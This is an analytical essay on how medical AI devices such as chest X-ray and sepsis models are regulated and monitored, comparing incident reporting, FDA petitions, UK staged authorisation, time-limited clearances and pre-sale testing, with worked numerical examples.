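Recalls begin when somebody notices a problem, and missed diagnoses are hard to notice. Suppose the 200 hospitals see 8,000 collapsed lungs a year and the software misses 10% of them, or 800. Radiologists find 600 of these and don't follow up on the software's error. Of the other 200 patients, 100 get the right diagnosis from a later scan. In ten of those cases somebody checks the software's result for the first X-ray, and in two they report the miss.

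Suppose an update cuts sensitivity from 90% to 80%. The software then misses 1,600 collapsed lungs instead of 800, and reports rise from two a year to four. Even without the update, chance would produce four or more reports in about one year out of seven, so the company would have little reason to investigate.

A single incident report of a missed case wouldn't prove that the software is faulty. Its label gives a sensitivity of 90%, so hospitals should already expect it to miss about one in ten patients who have the condition. Only a rate can show that the software has become worse, and incident reports can't provide one because they don't include the number of patients the software read correctly.

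ABHI, which represents British device makers, accepts that conventional enforcement suits "tangible failures" better than misleading outputs, bias or gradual decline, which it says require performance monitoring. According to the news site HTN, a public body responding to a British call for evidence wanted monitoring to cover missed disease and near-misses. To detect these, a hospital would have to match the software's results with patients' later scans and diagnoses, including those of patients the software had cleared.

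Doctors notice false alarms much more easily than missed disease, because each false alarm interrupts their work. A company that relies on complaints could therefore raise its AI's operating threshold to please customers, without hearing that the AI misses more disease as a result.

### The Epic sepsis model

Hospitals used a weak model for years before an outside test showed that it performed poorly. Epic, a large American supplier of electronic patient records, built the model to estimate each hospital patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it without any FDA review. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) tested it on the records of 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan.

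Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 in its own documents, but Wong and colleagues measured 0.63. At the threshold they examined, the model raised an alert for 6,971 stays (18%), of which 843 involved sepsis. It missed the other 1,709 sepsis cases, so its sensitivity was 33%, and only 12% of its alerts were correct. Doctors were already treating most of the patients with sepsis it found. Only 183 of them, or 7% of all patients with sepsis, had not received antibiotics promptly.

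Incident reports were unlikely to reveal that Epic's sepsis model was missing cases, because doctors often recognised sepsis without an alert and had no reason to blame the software when they failed to recognise it. Wong and colleagues tested the model using only stored records, so Epic or a regulator could have required the same test before any hospital switched the model on.

The model is now mainly of historical interest. Epic released a second version in 2022 and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' records before using it. Local training may make the model suit a hospital's patients better, but it also gives each hospital a different model, so a good result at one hospital doesn't show that the new version will be accurate at another.

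### Harrison.ai's petition

Harrison.ai, the Australian company whose petition the FDA refused in April 2026, wanted monitoring after sale to replace some reviews before sale. According to Discoveries in Health Policy (2025), the company argued that American rules limit what radiology AI can do compared with products in Europe and Asia, and add costs without a matching gain in safety.

Under the conditions in a Federal Register notice (2025), a company that already had a 510(k) clearance could sell further products of the same general kind without a new one, provided it had a "robust" plan for monitoring them and measures for transparency and user training. Triage software would need an earlier clearance for triage software, while a clearance for any one of the other three types would cover all three. Those three types include both software that detects tooth decay and software that diagnoses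 breast cancer, so a company with a clearance only for the first could apparently have sold the second without review.

The special controls would have stayed in force, so the company would still have had to test its software on important cohorts, but nobody outside the company would have checked the tests before sale. The dispute was therefore about whether the FDA's check finds important problems.

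The FDA's best evidence was that it had put every application under one product code on hold, even those from companies with an earlier clearance. But a hold only pauses the review while the company answers questions. It's unclear how many of these products would have harmed patients, and how many applications just lacked an explanation or a table.

In its reply, the FDA also argued that a clearance may not show that a company is proficient even in the methods it used for the cleared device. Carey reports that a company has to assemble representative patients and choose a reference standard again for each new disease. For example, a company that has learned to confirm collapsed lungs with same-day CT scans still has to learn how to confirm breast cancer.

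The petition's weakest part was its monitoring plan. Each company would have judged its own product's risk and decided what monitoring was proportionate, and the petition gave the FDA no way to assess the plan. According to *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices* in Becker's Hospital Review, the agency cited the limits of post-market monitoring among its reasons for refusing. Most of the more than 45 public comments opposed the petition.

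The FDA also had a deadline, because by law a petition of this kind succeeds automatically if the agency doesn't respond within 180 days. Harrison.ai submitted its petition on 22 October 2025, and the FDA refused it on 1 April 2026, about three weeks before the deadline. The agency suggested that companies use predetermined change control plans instead. Harrison.ai has continued to work with the FDA. According to the company's press release, *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026), the FDA gave its software for drafting radiology reports a "breakthrough" designation in November 2026, though this status is not an authorisation.

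### More uncertainty in exchange for monitoring

In August 2026, four months after the refusal, the FDA raised a similar trade-off in its discussion paper on generative AI. The agency is considering whether it may be appropriate to accept more uncertainty before sale and rely more on monitoring afterwards, MedTech Dive reports. The two positions can be reconciled because the products differ. Nobody can test every conversation with a chat assistant, so testing will always leave some uncertainty. An X-ray detector has a much narrower task, and the company can measure its accuracy on stored images.

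But the limits of monitoring that the FDA cited in April apply at least as much to generative AI. A patient who gets bad advice from a chat assistant may never learn that it was bad. Kayla Cristales, a lawyer who advises on medical devices, expects the FDA to rely heavily on companies for updates about their own products. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that standards for monitoring are still looser than they should be. She thinks vendors are responsible for keeping their products working well, but in her experience they don't always do so. Large academic hospitals such as hers check AI tools themselves, but a small rural hospital may not have the staff to do this.

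The FDA is already testing a form of this trade in a pilot called Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes (TEMPO). Participating companies can sell their products without first getting authorisation while they collect data from patients in ordinary use. One company, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioural therapy through phone calls with an AI voice agent. Public money pays for much of the care through a Medicare programme that runs alongside the pilot and ties part of its payments to patients' results.

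Such data can show whether patients improve on average, which stored records can't show for a new product. They are much less likely to reveal a rare and dangerous mistake. Suppose 2,000 people use a voice therapist, 20 of them call it while suicidal, and the software mishandles 5% of such calls. There is a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) that it handles all 20 calls properly. Even if it mishandles one, the average depression score will hardly move. The company could have actors make 300 such calls before launch, and should expect to find about 15 failures without putting a patient at risk.

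### Learner plates for new models in Britain

British regulators are planning a similar trade-off with closer supervision. On 10 September 2026, an independent commission set up by the MHRA a year earlier recommended staged authorisation, which it compares to a learner driver's L-plates. Hospitals would first use a new model under close supervision and tight limits, and fuller authorisation would follow once there was evidence that the model was safe and performed well, according to the MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026). The commission also wants continuous monitoring throughout a product's life, a public source of safety information on each device, and stronger enforcement powers.

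HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* describes a system in which the first users would be healthcare providers that can show they are ready for AI, with extra controls on risk. Contracts would divide the duties between the manufacturer and the provider, so that frontline staff don't carry all the responsibility. Manufacturers would report on performance more regularly and could face fines for breaking the law.

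In an earlier call for evidence, 73% of respondents disagreed that the current British framework ensures safety and performance, and 61% thought its clinical evidence requirements were insufficient. The respondents were not a random sample, but few of them defended the current rules.

The government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October, according to the MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations on the Regulation of AI* (2026). On the same day, the MHRA opened applications for the third phase of AI Airlock, its programme for trying out regulatory methods on real products. This phase will focus on monitoring after sale (Health Research Authority, *Government response to AI in healthcare recommendations published*, 2026). One conclusion of the second phase was that controlled testing alone doesn't adequately reproduce how products perform in use. The MHRA's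 *AI Airlock Phase 2 Programme Report* describes monitoring as adding to the evidence gathered before sale, not replacing it.

A supervised stage would be a good way to find failures like those Google's retinal system had in Thailand. Staff at a few hospitals would soon notice slow connections, rejected photographs or files in the wrong format, and relatively few patients would be affected.

The stage would be a poor test of generalisation if the MHRA chose hospitals only for their readiness. The hospitals most ready for AI are likely to be big teaching hospitals with new machines and research staff, like the three that supplied the imagined company's training data. The software could pass its supervised year there, gain full authorisation, and then go to the town where patients have tuberculosis scars. The MHRA could avoid this by requiring some of the first hospitals to have older machines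 or unusual patients, and by giving those hospitals the staff to take part.

Even then, measuring performance in small groups would take too long. Ten hospitals that each see 40 collapsed lungs a year would supply 400 cases annually. If old machines took 5% of those X-rays, the company would get 20 relevant cases a year and would need almost seven years to reach 138. It could probably find that many in hospital archives within months.

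Supervision also costs money. The health department funds most of the MHRA's work on devices, and fees cover the rest, according to the UK government's *The regulation of artificial intelligence as a medical device*. Hospitals would have to give up staff time. Jennifer Dixon, who runs the Health Foundation, the commission's research partner, said the real test will be whether the NHS has the capacity and skills to monitor AI at the scale now needed.

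### Has the software changed, or the patients?

Results from continuous monitoring can mislead. In *Learning, Potential, and Retention*, FDA scientists Burgon, Sahiner and colleagues (2026) point out that even a locked model can get worse over time as its surroundings change. If the company updates the model, it usually tests the new version on newer data, so its score may be better only because the newer cases are easier.

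Their solution is to run the old version on the new data as well. Call the old and new versions M₀ and M₁, the old and new test data D₀ and D₁, and a version's score on a set of data S(M|D). Burgon and colleagues define two quantities:

learning = S(M₁|D₁) − S(M₀|D₁)

potential = S(M₀|D₀) − S(M₀|D₁)

Learning is the improvement due to the update. Potential is how much harder the new data are for the old version. The change the company would normally report is learning minus potential.

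Suppose the old chest X-ray model had an AUC of 0.85 on last year's patients and 0.91 on this year's, while the new model has 0.90 on this year's. Learning is −0.01 because the update made the software slightly worse, and potential is −0.06 because this year's patients were easier to diagnose. The company might still announce a gain of 0.05 by comparing the new model's score on this year's patients with the old model's score on last year's.

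Burgon and colleagues tried this on chest X-rays while changing the mix of sources and machine types over five steps. When the mix changed quickly, the model scored best at the step where the new data was least challenging for the previous version. They also recommend testing each new version on older data to see whether it has lost accuracy on patients it still has to serve. For the imagined company, this would show whether an update for new machines had harmed performance on old ones.

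A regulator could require all of these comparisons at little extra cost, because running an old model again costs much less than finding out the true diagnoses of this year's patients.

### Clearances that expire

Lee and colleagues suggest either requiring a prospective evaluation or issuing time-limited clearances that would lapse unless the company supplied confirmatory data. Abulibdeh and colleagues also propose building evidence in stages.

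A clearance that expires after two years gives a company a strong reason to finish its follow-up study on time, because it would otherwise have to stop selling the product. With a permanent clearance, the company can keep selling even if it never finishes the study. The company would pay for the study, and the regulator could specify in advance which hospitals and patient groups it must cover.

But the regulator has to be willing to let a clearance lapse. After two years, 200 hospitals may have built the software into their work and cut radiologists' hours because of it. Withdrawing it could then harm patients too, and the company would certainly make that argument. A milder penalty, such as barring new sales or removing only the claims the company hasn't confirmed, would be more credible.

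A study finished by the deadline will also miss any problem it doesn't measure. A two-year study of average sensitivity would comply with such a rule even if it never tested the AI on old machines.

### Warning the doctor about an unusual image

Coleman's proposed outlier warning, Digital Similarity Analysis, would come before the software influences a patient's care. The doctor could then decide against using the software, have someone check its result, or give the result less weight.

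The warning would depend on a similarity score that combines four measures:

- how closely the image resembles the training images as a whole
- what share of the training images it closely resembles
- how closely it resembles the test images as a whole
- how closely it resembles the most similar test image

Coleman would give the test images more weight, because the company has measured how well the software performs on them. The manufacturer or an outside firm would run the check on its own secure computers, so the company would not have to publish its images. He expects the cost to be low because the same checking software could serve many products.

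Coleman prefers a similarity check to independent certification, which he thinks might be too expensive for rural hospitals and would describe a product at only one point in time. But a similarity check doesn't measure how often the software is right, as certification would. Coleman acknowledges that an outlier warning doesn't predict an error, and that developers would need tests to decide how unusual an image must be to trigger a warning.

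Those tests could be disappointing. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 X-rays trigger a warning, and the software misreads 10 of those 50 and 76 of the other 950. Doctors would be warned about 10 of the 86 errors (12%), and four out of five warnings would be for X-rays the software had read correctly.

The check might miss grainy images too. Coleman suggests that developers could use the structural similarity index, among other measures, but this index barely changed when Erenstein and colleagues simulated much lower X-ray doses. A check that relied heavily on this index could treat a very grainy X-ray as normal.

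At a rural hospital with an old machine, most images might trigger a warning, and doctors would soon ignore the warnings. The check could be more useful there before the hospital buys the product. The hospital could run 500 stored X-rays through the check, without needing any diagnoses, and learn whether the company had ever tested the software on similar images.

### What can wait

| Arrangement | Failures it would catch | How late | Who pays |
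|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reports and recalls | Breakdowns, and errors that somebody notices | A median of 458 days, for devices that companies recalled | Mainly the company |
| Harrison.ai's petition (refused) | Whatever the company chose to monitor | After sale, with no fixed limit | The company |
| TEMPO | Poor average results in patients | After enough patients have used the product | The company for data; Medicare for much of the care |
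| British staged authorisation | Problems with staff, files and machines at the first hospitals | During the supervised stage | The company, hospitals and taxpayers |
| Time-limited clearance | Whatever the required study measures | By the expiry date | The company |
| Coleman's similarity check | Images unlike the company's data, whether or not the software is wrong | Before the doctor relies on the result | The company, and hospitals through the price |

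Testing before sale has a cost too, because patients go without a useful product in the meantime. Suppose the 200 hospitals see 7,600 collapsed lungs a year on modern X-ray machines and 400 on old ones. With the software, radiologists find 1% more of the collapsed lungs on modern machines, or 76 patients a year. On old machines they find 10% fewer, or 40 patients, because they trust the software when it wrongly reports a clear lung. The company doesn't know about the problem with old machines, and would need six months to test for it. Over two years, the regulator's choices work out as follows:

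- **Allow sale for all machines at once, and find the fault after two years:** 152 extra patients diagnosed on modern machines and 80 missed on old ones, a net gain of 72.
- **Wait six months for the test, then allow sale for modern machines only:** a gain of 114.
- **Allow sale for modern machines at once, and test old ones in the meantime:** a gain of 152.

Selling the software immediately for use on all machines would be better than waiting six months only if, within about 11 months, monitoring found the fault and hospitals stopped using the software on old machines. That is very unlikely with two or three incident reports a year from 200 hospitals.

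The third option resembles what the ethicists Robert Vandersluis and Julian Savulescu call selective deployment, which Coleman discusses. One of their examples is a breast cancer model trained only on women, which they argue should be used on women but withheld from men. Coleman objects that a group's absence from the training data doesn't prove the software will fail for that group, so a restriction could deny people a benefit for no reason. This is a good argument for testing the software on the group quickly, but a weaker one for selling it for use on them before testing, since that absence doesn't prove the software will work either.

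As with operating thresholds, it is easier to set restrictions by machine than by ethnicity or skin tone, and a hospital whose machine is excluded may be able to use another. The company could also build the restriction into the software, so that it rejects images from models of X-ray machine it hasn't been tested on. But a regulator can only restrict use for groups that someone has identified. If the software fails on patients with old tuberculosis scars, and nobody has recorded who has them, it will fail on those patients from the first day of sale.

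Some evidence can only be collected after approval, because stored images can't show how radiologists will behave after three years with the software, whether a new disease will cause it to make mistakes, or whether it makes one catastrophic error in 50,000 patients. But a company can use archived images to measure accuracy on old machines and grainy X-rays before the first sale. If a regulator postpones those tests, patients bear the risk while the company saves a few months and the cost of a study.
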